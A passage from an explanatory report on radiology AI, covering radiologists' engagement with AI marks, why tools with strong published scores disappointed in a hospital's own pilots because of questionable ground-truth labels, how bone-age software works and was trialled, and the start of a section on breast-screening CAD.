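Results from another task on chest scans suggest that the type of image doesn't determine whether radiologists agree with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 187 radiologists in the period when they had software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software flagged a scan, they also diagnosed a clot in 84.1% of cases, and when it didn't, they agreed in 97.2%. At Urbanside, by contrast, the chest radiologists concluded that most of the extra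 marks were false alarms. Radiologists usually look for both nodules and clots on CT, so they had similar means of checking the AI in both places. The agreement rates don't show whether they used them, because a radiologist who examines a correct flag and one who simply accepts it are counted the same way.

### Did the radiologists set aside accurate tools?

Published research had found that the lung and breast tools in the Urbanside study detected cancer about as well as radiologists, and that the bone-age tool nearly always agreed with pediatric radiologists on whether a child was normal for their age. A leader of AI research at the hospital told the researchers that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well.

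Nobody compared the AI results with what later happened to Urbanside's patients, so none of this shows how accurate the tools were there. The bone-age research measures agreement with other radiologists, so it doesn't show that the software was right when a radiologist disagreed with it.

A tool's accuracy alone is also not enough to judge whether a radiologist should examine its marks. At Urbanside the radiologist had already read the scan, so the tool could help only by finding something she had missed. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer and that the radiologist and the software each find 8. The software adds nothing if it finds the same 8, and at best it finds the 2 she missed. If it finds those 2 but also marks harmless spots in 300 healthy women, she has to reject about 150 harmless marks for every useful one. At 100 patients a day, she would see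 one useful mark in a working week, and she may not recognise it.

A radiologist could therefore have sensible reasons for ignoring a tool that matched her in published tests. This doesn't prove that dismissing the marks was right, since two cancers in 1,000 women would justify a good deal of tedious checking.

Dr. L judged an area benign that the software had left unmarked, but little can be learned from a single patient. Her judgment was only a radiologist's opinion, and it wasn't independent of the AI result, because she had already opened that result when she decided. She may have given it little weight, since she had said the results weren't worth her time to evaluate.

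Even an independent match would be weak evidence. If nine in ten recalled women have nothing wrong (another invented figure), software that never marked anything would match the final reading nine times in ten.

### How later researchers have used the account

Later work on AI and medical judgment mostly builds on the study. Pieper and Gleasure (2025), in *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, cite it to support the view that people and AI work better together when people critically consider the output. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence from Urbanside, where nobody measured whether the radiologists who checked the output made better diagnoses. In their own case study, in the radiology branch of a medical care centre, Pieper and Gleasure found that specialists and non-specialists used the AI very differently. Expertise may therefore be another factor. The Urbanside study could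 hardly have shown this, because everyone the 2022 article covers was a specialist or about to become one.

*How AI-Based Systems Can Induce Reflections*, a study of physicians diagnosing X-rays with AI support, found that physicians reflected more critically when they thought the system disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed. This is plausible for a single reading, but it doesn't explain the difference between departments at Urbanside, where disagreement was common in all three and only the chest radiologists regularly followed it up with a thorough check.

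### A comparison that could separate the explanations

The three departments differ in the organ, the image, the form of the AI result, the number of patients, the age of the tool and the consequences of a mistake. With six differences and only three departments, several explanations fit equally well. The observations also all come from one well-resourced US teaching hospital using 2019 software. Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that unengaged use would be more common in hospitals with fewer resources, some of which had rushed to buy AI. They also suggest that radiologists might check more if a regulator required them to explain why they overruled a result. Their study could not test either idea.

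A better comparison would keep the radiologists and the scans the same and change one thing at a time. The same chest radiologists could read lung CTs with circles on some and only a score for the whole scan on others. If they checked the AI results only when there were circles, that would show that marking the location mattered. Giving breast radiologists six minutes instead of three for a random half of their patients would test the effect of time pressure. Raising the breast tool's cut-off, so that it marked fewer harmless spots, would show whether false alarms had led radiologists to ignore its marks, although that habit might take months to fade.

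Smaller hospitals would be a cheaper place to test whether department culture explains the difference, because the same radiologist may read both lung CTs and mammograms there. If she examined the AI's lung marks but dismissed its breast marks on the same afternoon, culture could not be the reason. Researchers would need to record what she did after each mark, such as scrolling, zooming or opening an older scan. They would also need biopsies and later scans to show which marks were right.

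## Why did AI tools with high published accuracy disappoint in the hospital's own tests?

To decide which AI tools the hospital should use next, radiology managers at Urbanside tested five with excellent published scores, but all five disappointed them. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the scores were less reliable than they looked. A score measures how well a tool's answers match its ground truth, the labels treated as correct, and the managers came to doubt whether those labels were right.

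The researchers followed 23 managers from January to November 2019. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings of one to two hours each and held 22 interviews. Most of the managers still read scans every day or every week, so they could compare a tool's results with their own work.

### Five tools and their published scores

The bone-age tool was probably the one the pediatric radiologists already had. The other four were separate from the lung and breast software in the reading rooms. The mammogram tool circled places it classed as malignant and gave the whole image a score. After the radiologist drew boxes around a suspicious spot in the breast, the ultrasound tool sorted it into one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant. The chest tool sorted X-rays by disease so abnormal ones could move up the queue. The brain tool outlined three regions of a tumour on MRI so doctors could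 measure its volume.

| Tool | Published score | Source of the published labels | Standard in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 for ages within 12 months of the experts' | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Mammogram | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram | One breast radiologist, at least for most cases |
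| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above the experts' average | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | One radiologist for most cases, pathology or three-month follow-up for the rest |
| Chest triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 categories, 0.85 for one | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Brain tumour | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 for the three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |

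These scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The brain tumour figures are Dice scores, which measure how much two outlines overlap. Each is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the tool and the expert each outline 10 square centimetres and share 8 of them, the score is 16/20, or 0.8.

In the bone-age figure, an estimate counts as correct if it falls within 12 months of the age the experts assigned. If the experts put a child's bone age at 12 years, the tool could give any age from 11 to 13 without lowering its score. It could score 0.989 and still give ages that radiologists wanted to correct, as often happened at Urbanside.

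For each pilot, the managers chose radiologists at the hospital to label a set of scans, ran the tool on the same scans and calculated how well its results matched the radiologists' labels. The study reports the managers' reactions but not the results. Vivian, who was assessing the brain tumour tool, called its outlines "atrocious" and complained that they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Anthony found the results "far more discrepant than I expected". *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, reports that "several" of the tools did extremely poorly, whereas the 2021 study reports that all five performed poorly.

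Without the figures, nobody outside the hospital can tell whether a tool's score fell from 0.93 to 0.90 or to 0.60. An outline that includes the scalp is clearly wrong even if the labels are unreliable. A low score on mammograms or bone ages is harder to interpret, because the tool, the hospital's own labels or both could be wrong. Tools also tend to lose accuracy on patients and scanners unlike those in their training data, which could explain part of the drop even if every label was right.

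### Who made the labels, and how

The managers began with the AUC because radiologists learn to judge any new imaging equipment by it. Next they asked who had made the labels. Nadia said she would trust a bone-age tool more if its labels came from pediatric radiologists who had done thousands of readings than from newly trained college students. According to the study, three pediatric radiologists had made the published labels, but the managers were frustrated by how hard it was to find this out.

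After the pilots went badly, the managers looked at how the experts had reached their answers. They learned that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's published test had judged each mammogram without seeing the woman's earlier images. The developers set the test up this way to make the comparison fair, since the tool used only the current mammogram. But radiologists regard ignoring earlier images as malpractice, and Lola said the test was "not even close to real practice".

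How much this matters depends on where the labels came from, and the accounts conflict. The 2021 study's table of the five tools lists biopsy results as the labels, but its text says radiologists made the labels without earlier images. The 2023 article says a panel made them from a single mammogram.

If the labels came from biopsies, the tool's score of 0.93 is sound, but its lead of 0.11 over the radiologists is suspect because they were tested without evidence they would normally have used. If radiologists supplied the labels, the 0.93 is suspect too. Biopsies seem more likely, since the tool could hardly have outscored radiologists when their own judgments were the labels, unless a separate group had supplied them.

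The ultrasound tool's labels were also based on good evidence, either pathology or a diagnosis a year later. The managers objected that the tool used two cropped images and no clinical information about the patient. Their concern is reasonable, but a tool that uses little information can still be accurate, and testing it against reliable labels would show whether it is.

The pilots could not do that for either breast tool. For most patients, they compared the tool's result with one radiologist's opinion, which is weaker evidence than the developers seem to have had. When the two disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was wrong.

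### Were the experts' answers right?

To explain the brain tumour results, the managers projected a label drawn by their own neuroradiologist. Yanis pointed out patchy areas in the middle of the tumour. Each manager then described how they would have outlined it, and their approaches varied widely. Neuroradiology has several accepted methods that produce different outlines of the same tumour. Vivian conceded that the label met the hospital's protocol but wondered whether the protocol itself was good.

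Nadia had similar doubts about bone age. She didn't know how often pediatric radiologists agreed with one another, or with their own earlier readings of the same hand. Leslie said, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

What happens to a patient afterwards doesn't always show whether the diagnosis was right. A patient who never comes back may have been diagnosed correctly and treated successfully. But the patient may also have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or got worse because of one and gone to another hospital. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at between 10% and 20% of cases.

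The researchers explain the managers' difficulty with a distinction between know-what and know-how, which draws on the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. *Know-what* is the recorded answer an expert gives, such as "malignant" or "12 years". *Know-how* is the practised skill the expert uses to reach it. For a breast radiologist, this includes comparing earlier mammograms, ordering an ultrasound when the images conflict and asking a colleague for a second opinion. A label records only the answer, so it leaves out how the radiologist reached it and how sure they were.

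The profession often judges radiologists by their know-how. A radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted procedure. AUC, by contrast, measures only how well a tool's answers match the labels.

The distinction is useful for spotting weak labels, because a radiologist who labels one image with no history and no earlier scans may give an answer that she would have changed at work. It is less convincing as an explanation of why a tool performs badly. A network doesn't have to work the way a radiologist does to detect cancer, and if a biopsy supplies the label, it makes no difference how either of them reached the answer. The study also didn't test whether labels made with all of a radiologist's usual evidence would have improved any of the five tools. The 2023 article reports that the managers decided to build a new mammogram tool with better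 labels, but not how it performed.

### Why three tools went forward

The hospital moved ahead with the bone-age, brain tumour and chest triage tools, while the two breast tools stalled. This looks backwards, because the breast tools had been tested against biopsies, while the labels for the other three were based entirely on expert opinion.

In breast imaging, though, the managers knew what would count as good evidence and that their pilots lacked it. Savannah said it takes at least a year to find out which apparently healthy women had cancer. Stella reported that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had each been wrong in many cases. The ultrasound tool also slowed the work, since somebody had to draw the boxes. The managers could not justify these drawbacks without a clear benefit.

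For brain tumours and bone age, no such evidence was available, and the managers hoped the tools might bring some consistency to tasks on which experts disagreed. Vivian considered the existing way of measuring tumours so "horrible" that almost anything would be better. This is a poor argument, because the tool had just outlined a scalp, and a volume that looks precise can mislead doctors more than a measurement they already know is rough.

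One advantage of the chest tool was that a radiologist would still read every X-ray. Leslie did not mind if it flagged too many cases as urgent, as long as it missed no urgent ones. It is not reported whether the tool met that condition in the pilot. The department chair's earlier approval may have mattered as much as the tool's accuracy.

### How a fallible label changes the score

Suppose two radiologists, Ann and Ben, each answer a yes/no question correctly in 90% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so Ann and Ben also agree when both are wrong, which means they agree in 82% of cases.

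If a hospital uses Ann's answers as the labels, a perfect tool scores 90%, because its answers differ from hers in the 10% of cases where she is wrong. A tool as accurate as Ben, whose mistakes are unrelated to Ann's, scores 82%. A tool that copies Ann, including her mistakes, scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time. A hospital that chose by score would buy the tool that copies Ann and reject the perfect one.

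A similar problem can arise when the same radiologists label both the training images and the test images, since the network learns their habits and scores well for matching them. In its pilots, Urbanside compared the tools with different radiologists. A tool that had matched its developers' radiologists almost perfectly would score lower wherever Urbanside's radiologists had different habits, even if neither group was more accurate. Anthony suspected something similar when he asked whether the bone-age algorithm had learned slightly different standards from those taught at the hospital.

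Adding readers reduces the problem. If three radiologists as good as Ann vote, the majority is right in 97.2% of cases, so a perfect tool would score 97.2% against their labels. But this calculation also assumes that the readers' mistakes are unrelated. If a tumour looks harmless to all three, the majority label will still be wrong.

### Disagreement in public image sets

Radiologists can disagree much more than Ann and Ben. LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that researchers use to develop and test lung nodule software. Four experienced radiologists marked each scan alone, then reviewed their marks alongside the anonymised marks of the other three, without having to agree. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 spots as nodules of three millimetres or larger, but all four marked only 928 of them, or 34.7%.

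A tool that found exactly those 928 nodules would have a sensitivity of 100% if a nodule needed four votes to count, and about 35% if it needed only one. Researchers still use the set. For example, *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, a 2026 analysis of outlining methods, takes its reference outlines from these radiologists.

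Collections of chest X-rays are often too large for radiologists to label by hand, so developers use software to extract labels from the written reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, a set of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital labelled this way. Their software searched the summary of each report for 14 findings and marked each as positive, negative or uncertain. It marked pneumonia as positive in 2.4% of examinations and as uncertain in 8.3%. A developer who counts the uncertain examinations as pneumonia will have more than four times as many positive examples to train on as one who doesn't.

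Irvin and colleagues tested their model on 500 examinations. They took as correct the majority vote of five radiologists, who saw no patient history or earlier images. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across five findings. Its scores and 14 categories closely resemble those of the chest triage tool, but the two may be different models, because the Urbanside study doesn't name its tool and reports four labelers, not five.

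Software can misread a radiologist's report when labeling an X-ray from it. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a patient with Hodgkin's lymphoma and a fever. The radiologist wrote that nothing on the X-ray suggested pneumonia, but the software labeled the X-ray as pneumonia because the report contained the word. Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to review a sample of labels from two large public datasets, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of them.

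Newer language models can correct some of these errors. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,446 reports from a public set of chest CT scans. Its labels matched the existing ones in 96.4% of cases. Radiologists reviewed 97 general disagreements and sided with the new label in 72. Relabeling brings the labels closer to what the reports state, but if the radiologist missed a nodule, the corrected label will omit it too.

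Even a label that accurately reflects the report may not describe the image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for CheXpert's 500 test examinations, one from the five radiologists who had looked at the images and one from a radiologist who had read only the report summaries. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa across eight findings was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they treated uncertain labels.

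Some of these disagreements have causes other than error. A report on an intensive-care patient may leave out an enlarged heart because the finding isn't considered clinically relevant for such patients. In another case the report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", meaning less fluid in the lungs than before, but the radiologists who saw only the new image judged that there was no edema. The labeling rules also increased the disagreement, because the person reading reports had to leave a broad finding blank whenever a narrower one applied.

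Whether a test's labels come from the radiology reports or from the images can change which tool looks best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without the reports and the reports without the images, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Fytas and colleagues then scored a range of models against each set of labels. The scores and the ranking differed between the two sets, and for some diseases the best model under one set did badly under the other.

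Fytas and colleagues treat neither report labels nor image labels as the truth, since only report labels draw on the patient's history. They ask developers to justify their choice of label by the disease and the tool's purpose. A hospital should therefore check that two products were tested against the same kind of label before comparing their AUCs.

### Better labels and more honest scores

Pathology gives an answer that doesn't depend on another reading of the same scan. *Accuracy and reproducibility of tumor size measurement using a deep-learning–based CDSS* compares software measurements of lung tumours with the sizes that pathologists recorded after surgery. Two experienced radiologists also independently measured 33 of the tumours on the scans, which shows how much people differ on the same task. Comparison with pathology works only for patients who had surgery, so it can't show whether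 the software would have been right about the nodules that doctors decided to leave alone.

Follow-up covers those patients but takes time. Urbanside's breast pilots allowed three months of follow-up, but Savannah wanted at least a year. If both the tool and the radiologist call a woman healthy and her cancer appears ten months later, a three-month check counts both as correct.

Where neither is possible, a panel is better than a single reader, but a majority vote hides whether two of three experts agreed or all three did. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends keeping that uncertainty in the label and using versions of the AUC that accept probabilities. For example, a scan that two of three experts call diseased can count as two-thirds diseased and one-third healthy.

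Having several experts label every new case is expensive and often infeasible. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) proposes training a model on cases that several experts have labeled, so that it can predict how much experts would disagree on other cases. Such a model could warn a radiologist that a case is contentious, but it would give no warning where experts tend to agree on the wrong answer.

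Scores also need to account for how hard the cases are. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the correct answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labeling at random. A test full of such cases can't distinguish good tools from bad ones. Using only easy cases avoids this problem but leaves out the cases on which radiologists most want help. Hospitals could report one score for scans on which the labelers agreed and another for the rest.

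*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses counting bone marrow cells, a task on which trained pathologists disagree often enough to change some diagnoses. It argues that 94% accuracy against pathologists' labels is a real finding about a tool, but doesn't mean the tool is right about the patient 94% of the time. The true figure could be lower or higher.

For outlining tools, *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for designing and evaluating such software, recommends comparing a tool's score with how much human experts disagree. Urbanside could have done this by asking a second neuroradiologist to outline the same tumours. If the two neuroradiologists' outlines had overlapped with a Dice score of 0.8, a tool scoring 0.79 would have matched either of them about as closely as they matched each other. If their outlines had overlapped with a score of 0.95, the tool would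 have been clearly worse than a colleague.

Managers can do some of the checking before a pilot. The 2023 article advises them to ask the vendor where the labels came from and to treat reluctance to answer as a warning. For products that need approval in the United States, the FDA's website has this information. The managers at Urbanside found the ultrasound tool's labelers listed in its regulatory filing.

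## How does bone-age software work, and what in it can a radiologist check?

The managers at Urbanside did not know how often pediatric radiologists agree with one another about a bone age. Measurements by other researchers imply that two readers of the same X-ray typically differ by eight or nine months. Software can remove this variation because it always gives the same answer for the same image. Whether a radiologist can check that answer depends largely on whether the software assesses each bone separately or the whole hand at once.

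### Two ways to read a hand

In a growing child, each finger bone has a separate cap at one end, called the epiphysis, with a plate of cartilage between the cap and the shaft. The cap widens as the child matures. Towards the end of puberty the cartilage turns to bone, the cap fuses with the shaft, and the bone stops getting longer. A doctor who knows how far this process has gone can estimate how much more the child will grow. *Near-Adult Heights and Adult Height Predictions*, a study of children with long-term hormone disorders, describes bone age as pivotal in diagnosing these disorders and uses it to predict adult height.

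In the Greulich and Pyle method, the reader matches the whole hand to a picture in a 1959 atlas. The pictures come from healthy, fairly well-off American children X-rayed between 1931 and 1942. The method is quick, but if the fingers look like those of a nine-year-old and the wrist like that of a seven-year-old, the reader has to decide which counts for more.

The Tanner and Whitehouse method avoids that decision by scoring the bones separately. According to *Factors affecting prepubertal and pubertal bone age progression*, the reader assigns each bone a lettered stage, from A to H or I, based on the size and shape of its epiphysis and how far the growth plate has fused. Each stage has a point value, and the reader converts the total into a bone age. The method is more objective than the atlas but takes longer. The original reference data came from children in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s,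 and a 2001 revision adjusted for later changes in how fast children mature.

Readers of the atlas disagree a good deal. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, cite a study in which 12 people rated the same images. The standard deviation of their bone-age estimates (a measure of spread) was 0.58 years, or seven months. In another set, with six readers per image, it was 0.68 years, or about eight months. If two such readers make unrelated errors that follow a bell curve, their estimates for the same image will differ by eight or nine months on average.

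### Software that gives every bone an age

BoneXpert, which the Danish company Visiana launched in 2009, works bone by bone. Martin and colleagues, who include Hans Henrik Thodberg of Visiana, describe version 3:

1. The software traces the outlines of 21 tubular bones (those of the fingers and palm, plus the two forearm bones) and seven small wrist bones. It discards any bone whose shape or density is too unlike those in its training images.
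2. It turns the shape, brightness and texture of each bone into numbers. A formula fitted to that particular bone then converts them into an age.
3. It compares each bone's age with the average and discards the outliers. For a child over seven, an outlier is a bone more than 2.4 years from the average. The limit shrinks to 1.2 years at birth.
4. It averages the ages of the remaining tubular bones. The wrist bones get an average of their own.
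5. If fewer than eight tubular bones are left, it gives no bone age. It also rejects images that are too blurred or too heavily sharpened, and nearly mature hands in which it could not use the radius, the larger forearm bone at the wrist.

Software of this kind can give an age such as 11 years and 8 months because it averages 21 ages, and the average rarely falls on a whole year.

A long list of discarded bones is a reason for a radiologist to look closely at the X-ray. Martin and colleagues show four hands that had barely enough usable bones for BoneXpert to accept them. Several had abnormal bones, and two of them suggested a genetic disorder. BoneXpert also leaves out a bone in the little finger when it fuses too early, which is a common and harmless variant. Among 14,036 X-rays from US hospitals, the software rejected 59 (0.4%) because too few bones remained, and another 80 because the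 images were too sharp, which a hospital can fix by changing how it processes them.

### Networks that turn the whole hand into one number

In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a contest to estimate bone age from X-rays. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that the society gave entrants 12,611 hand X-rays for training, 1,425 for checking progress and 200 for the final test. Almost all entries used convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image so they can detect the same pattern wherever it appears.

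The winners were two radiology trainees from Toronto, Mark Cicero and Alexander Bilbily. According to *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal imaging*, they passed the X-ray through Google's Inception V3 network, which reduced the pixels to a list of numbers. They added the child's sex to the list, and further layers converted it into an age. Radiologists had assigned the ages used as training labels. A network of this kind does not need to identify individual bones or assign ages to them.

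The five best entries were off by 4.2 to 4.5 months on average, measured against the mean of six readers. *The automated Greulich and Pyle* gives a median error of 5.99 months for all 48 participants. BoneXpert's version 3 later had an error of 4.1 months on the same 200 X-rays, which was not significantly better than the winners. Like BoneXpert, the fourth-placed entry estimated a separate age for each bone, and it used 13 bones, as earlier versions of BoneXpert did.

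These errors include the six readers' own errors, because their average only approximates the true bone age, which Martin and colleagues define as the average that a very large number of experts would give. BoneXpert's root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than a plain average does, was 0.45 years against the six readers. Taking the readers' share to be 0.31 years, Martin and colleagues estimate that BoneXpert's error against the true bone age is √(0.45² − 0.31²) = 0.33 years, or four months. Their own figures seem to give a slightly smaller share, because 0.68 divided by √6 is 0.28, but this raises the result only to 0.35 years. With either estimate, the software is closer to the experts' average than a single expert usually is.

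### What each design leaves open to inspection

BoneXpert returns the X-ray with the outline and age of each bone drawn on it. A radiologist can see whether the outlines follow the bones, which bones the software left out, and whether the wrist or the fingers raised the average. With an age for each bone, Dr. D at Urbanside could have checked the suspicious ages against the atlas.

The image doesn't show why the software gave a particular bone an age of 7.4 years and not 8. Visiana trained the formulas for all 21 bones to predict the same whole-hand age from the same human ratings, so the 21 ages are not independent and can all be wrong together. In a set of X-rays from Los Angeles, the software's error was 0.75 years for African American girls and about 0.5 years for the other girls. A radiologist could not have detected this difference by checking the bone outlines on one girl's X-ray.

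A network that analyzes an image of the whole hand gives the radiologist a single number, the estimated bone age. *Artificial Intelligence Class Activation Mapping of Bone Age* describes an attempt to show which parts of the hand such a network uses. Maps for individual children highlighted spurious areas, so the researchers averaged the maps of 30 children at a time, and the averaged maps highlighted the wrist, thumb and knuckles. These maps help a radiologist understand the network in general, but they are less helpful for checking its estimate for a particular child.

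The software's failure to reject images it can't assess reliably may be the more serious weakness. Martin and colleagues mention a test in which researchers gave a bone-age network X-rays of shoulders and chests, and it returned ages for them without displaying a warning. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports on another network that performed well on X-rays from elsewhere but gave inconsistent ages after simple image changes of the kind normal processing produces. A radiologist would notice that an X-ray showed a shoulder, but probably not that its contrast had been slightly altered.

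Martin and colleagues, competitors of the networks' developers, concluded in 2022 that bone-age networks lack any such self-check. A developer could add one, or train a network to work in parts. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Effectiveness*, built a neural network around the Tanner and Whitehouse method and compared it with three pediatric radiologists.

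### The trial in six hospitals

Between 2018 and 2019, David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues tested a whole-image network in the routine work of six US centres. Chance decided whether the radiologist saw the AI's estimate for a given X-ray. The 93 radiologists read 792 examinations with it and 739 without. They knew that the figure came from software, they could accept or change it, and their own figure was final. Four experts, working without AI, set the reference age. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the results:

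| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Errors over 12 months | 13% | 9.3% |
| Errors over 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average gain is about 18 days of bone age. David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, wrote in an accompanying editorial that a gain this small was unlikely to matter clinically, and that saving 40 seconds a few times a day might not justify buying the software.

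Eng's team had foreseen that the AI could do harm if a radiologist deferred to a wrong estimate or overrode a right one. At one centre accuracy fell with AI, and overriding seems to have been the cause. Radiologists there replaced accurate estimates with worse ones more often than their colleagues elsewhere, although they were also the better readers. This looks like automation neglect, giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Skilled readers have good reason to trust themselves, which makes it harder for them to notice when the software is more accurate than they are.

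*Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain in a laboratory test. Six radiologists in Taiwan each read 200 X-rays with and without AI, in random order. Their average error was 8.9 months without AI and 5.5 months with it. With AI, 201 of the 1,200 readings improved by at least a year, and 28 got worse by at least a year.

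The software alone was off by only 3.1 months in that test, so on average the radiologists made its estimates worse. One junior radiologist, who rejected the fewest estimates, cut their error from 9.5 months to 3.6. Chang and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite having evidence that should have led them to reject it. In this test, though, a junior who simply accepted the software's estimate was usually right to do so.

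The test probably favored the software, because the two experts who set the correct ages, a radiologist and an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist), had apparently also labeled the Taiwanese images on which the developers trained the network. In an earlier experiment described in the musculoskeletal review, by contrast, assisted radiologists did better than the software alone.

### One boy's result

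One of the X-rays in Eng's trial shows when a disagreement matters. The boy was 140 months old, or 11 years and 8 months. Among healthy children over seven of the same age, bone age has a standard deviation of about 12 months. Radiologists commonly call a bone age normal if it lies within two standard deviations of the average, which for this boy means between 9 years 8 months and 13 years 8 months. (This treats the average bone age as equal to the child's real age, which is only roughly true.)

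| | Bone age | Behind his age | Standard deviations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, using the atlas | 8 years 9 months | 35 months | −2.9 | Delayed |
| Expert panel | 8 years 4½ months | 39½ months | −3.3 | Delayed |
| AI | 10 years 6 months | 14 months | −1.2 | Normal |

The radiologist's and the panel's estimates were four and a half months apart but led to the same conclusion. The AI's estimate was 21 months above the radiologist's, and a doctor who relied on it would have thought that a boy with a markedly delayed bone age was normal. The boy was randomly assigned to the group without AI, so his radiologist never saw the AI's estimate. If the radiologist had seen it and averaged the two estimates, the report would have given a bone age of 9 years and 7½ months, almost exactly on the border between normal and delayed.

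In another case from the trial, the radiologist was wrong. The radiologist estimated the bone age of a girl aged 6 years and 4 months at 5 years and 9 months, which is unremarkable. The AI's estimate was 3 years and 10 months, close to the panel's 3 years and 5 months, and both suggest a clear delay. She too was in the group without AI.

Most disagreements are much smaller, and a gap of several months changes the conclusion, and perhaps the treatment, only if the child is close to a limit of the normal range. The trial's figures for large errors are therefore more relevant to patients than the average error. The share of errors above two years fell by more than two-thirds, and errors of that size can make a delayed bone age look normal.

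Reducing error matters more when a doctor follows a child over time. Suppose two readers, each with a standard deviation of seven months, assess the same child a year apart. The child's bone age should advance by about twelve months, but the measured change will have an error of about ten. If software with a four-month error reads both X-rays, the error in the change falls below six months. According to Martin and colleagues, human error in a single reading adds 34% to the natural variance in bone age, while BoneXpert's adds 11%. Rubin's doubts are about the gain from helping a radiologist, and the gain from replacing the radiologist's number altogether may be larger.

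Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times* quotes Rubin's further objection that a trial using radiologists as the reference can't show that the software is better than they are. Adult height avoids this problem because no one has to read an X-ray to measure it. The study of children with hormone disorders compared height predictions based on BoneXpert with those based on three clinicians' readings, checking both against the near-adult heights the children reached.

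### Leaving the software to work alone

Visiana designed BoneXpert to replace the radiologist's bone-age reading completely. The best argument for using it that way comes from a study of 8,250 X-rays from Tübingen, Germany. In 121 of them, the software and the original reader differed by more than 1.8 years. Three doctors rated these again without seeing the earlier ages. Measured against their average, the original reader was off by more than 1.5 years in 72 cases and BoneXpert in six. The three doctors co-authored the study, and the method can't find cases in which reader and software made the same mistake, but neither limitation can explain a twelvefold difference.

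In *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022) asked European radiologists who already had BoneXpert how they used it. Of the 282 they invited, 97 answered. A third said the software had taken over bone-age assessment entirely, but only 17% had stopped looking at the X-rays. The main reason for looking, given by 60%, was to check for signs of disease such as abnormal bone development. Only 14% wanted to make sure the age was right. About 40% never changed the software's figure, and another 43% changed it in fewer than 5% of cases.

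The maker surveyed its own customers, and people who dislike a product may not reply. Still, their answers contrast sharply with Urbanside, where pediatric radiologists corrected their tool's figure in over two-thirds of cases. Accepting nearly every figure would count as unengaged augmentation if the radiologist never weighed it. But many of these radiologists had divided the work, leaving the measurement to the software and looking themselves for disease, which a bone age alone can't rule in or out. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for radiologists to keep doing so. It compared a commercial tool with routine reports on 1,516 children's hand X-rays and describes variability that depended on the child's disease.

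Most users named published performance data as important for their trust in BoneXpert, including 75% of those who had handed over bone age to it completely and 69% of the others. Its outlines and bone ages make it easier to check than its rivals, but only 25% of those who had handed over the task and 34% of the others named them as important. Their own department's tests mattered to even fewer, at 6% and 20%.

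## Do radiologists still have reason to ignore AI in breast screening?

The breast radiologists at Urbanside dismissed nearly all the marks their software drew, and research on older software largely supported them. In two large US studies, radiologists who used it were no more accurate than those who did not. The case for ignoring AI is weaker now, because screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have found more cancers using newer software, with little change in the number of women recalled for further tests. The Swedish programme also used the software to decide how many radiologists would look at each mammogram, and an individual radiologist cannot ignore that decision.

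### Hundreds of false marks for each cancer

Screening looks for cancer in women without symptoms, so nearly all the images are normal. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covered computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms by 2002, four years after the FDA approved it. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms.

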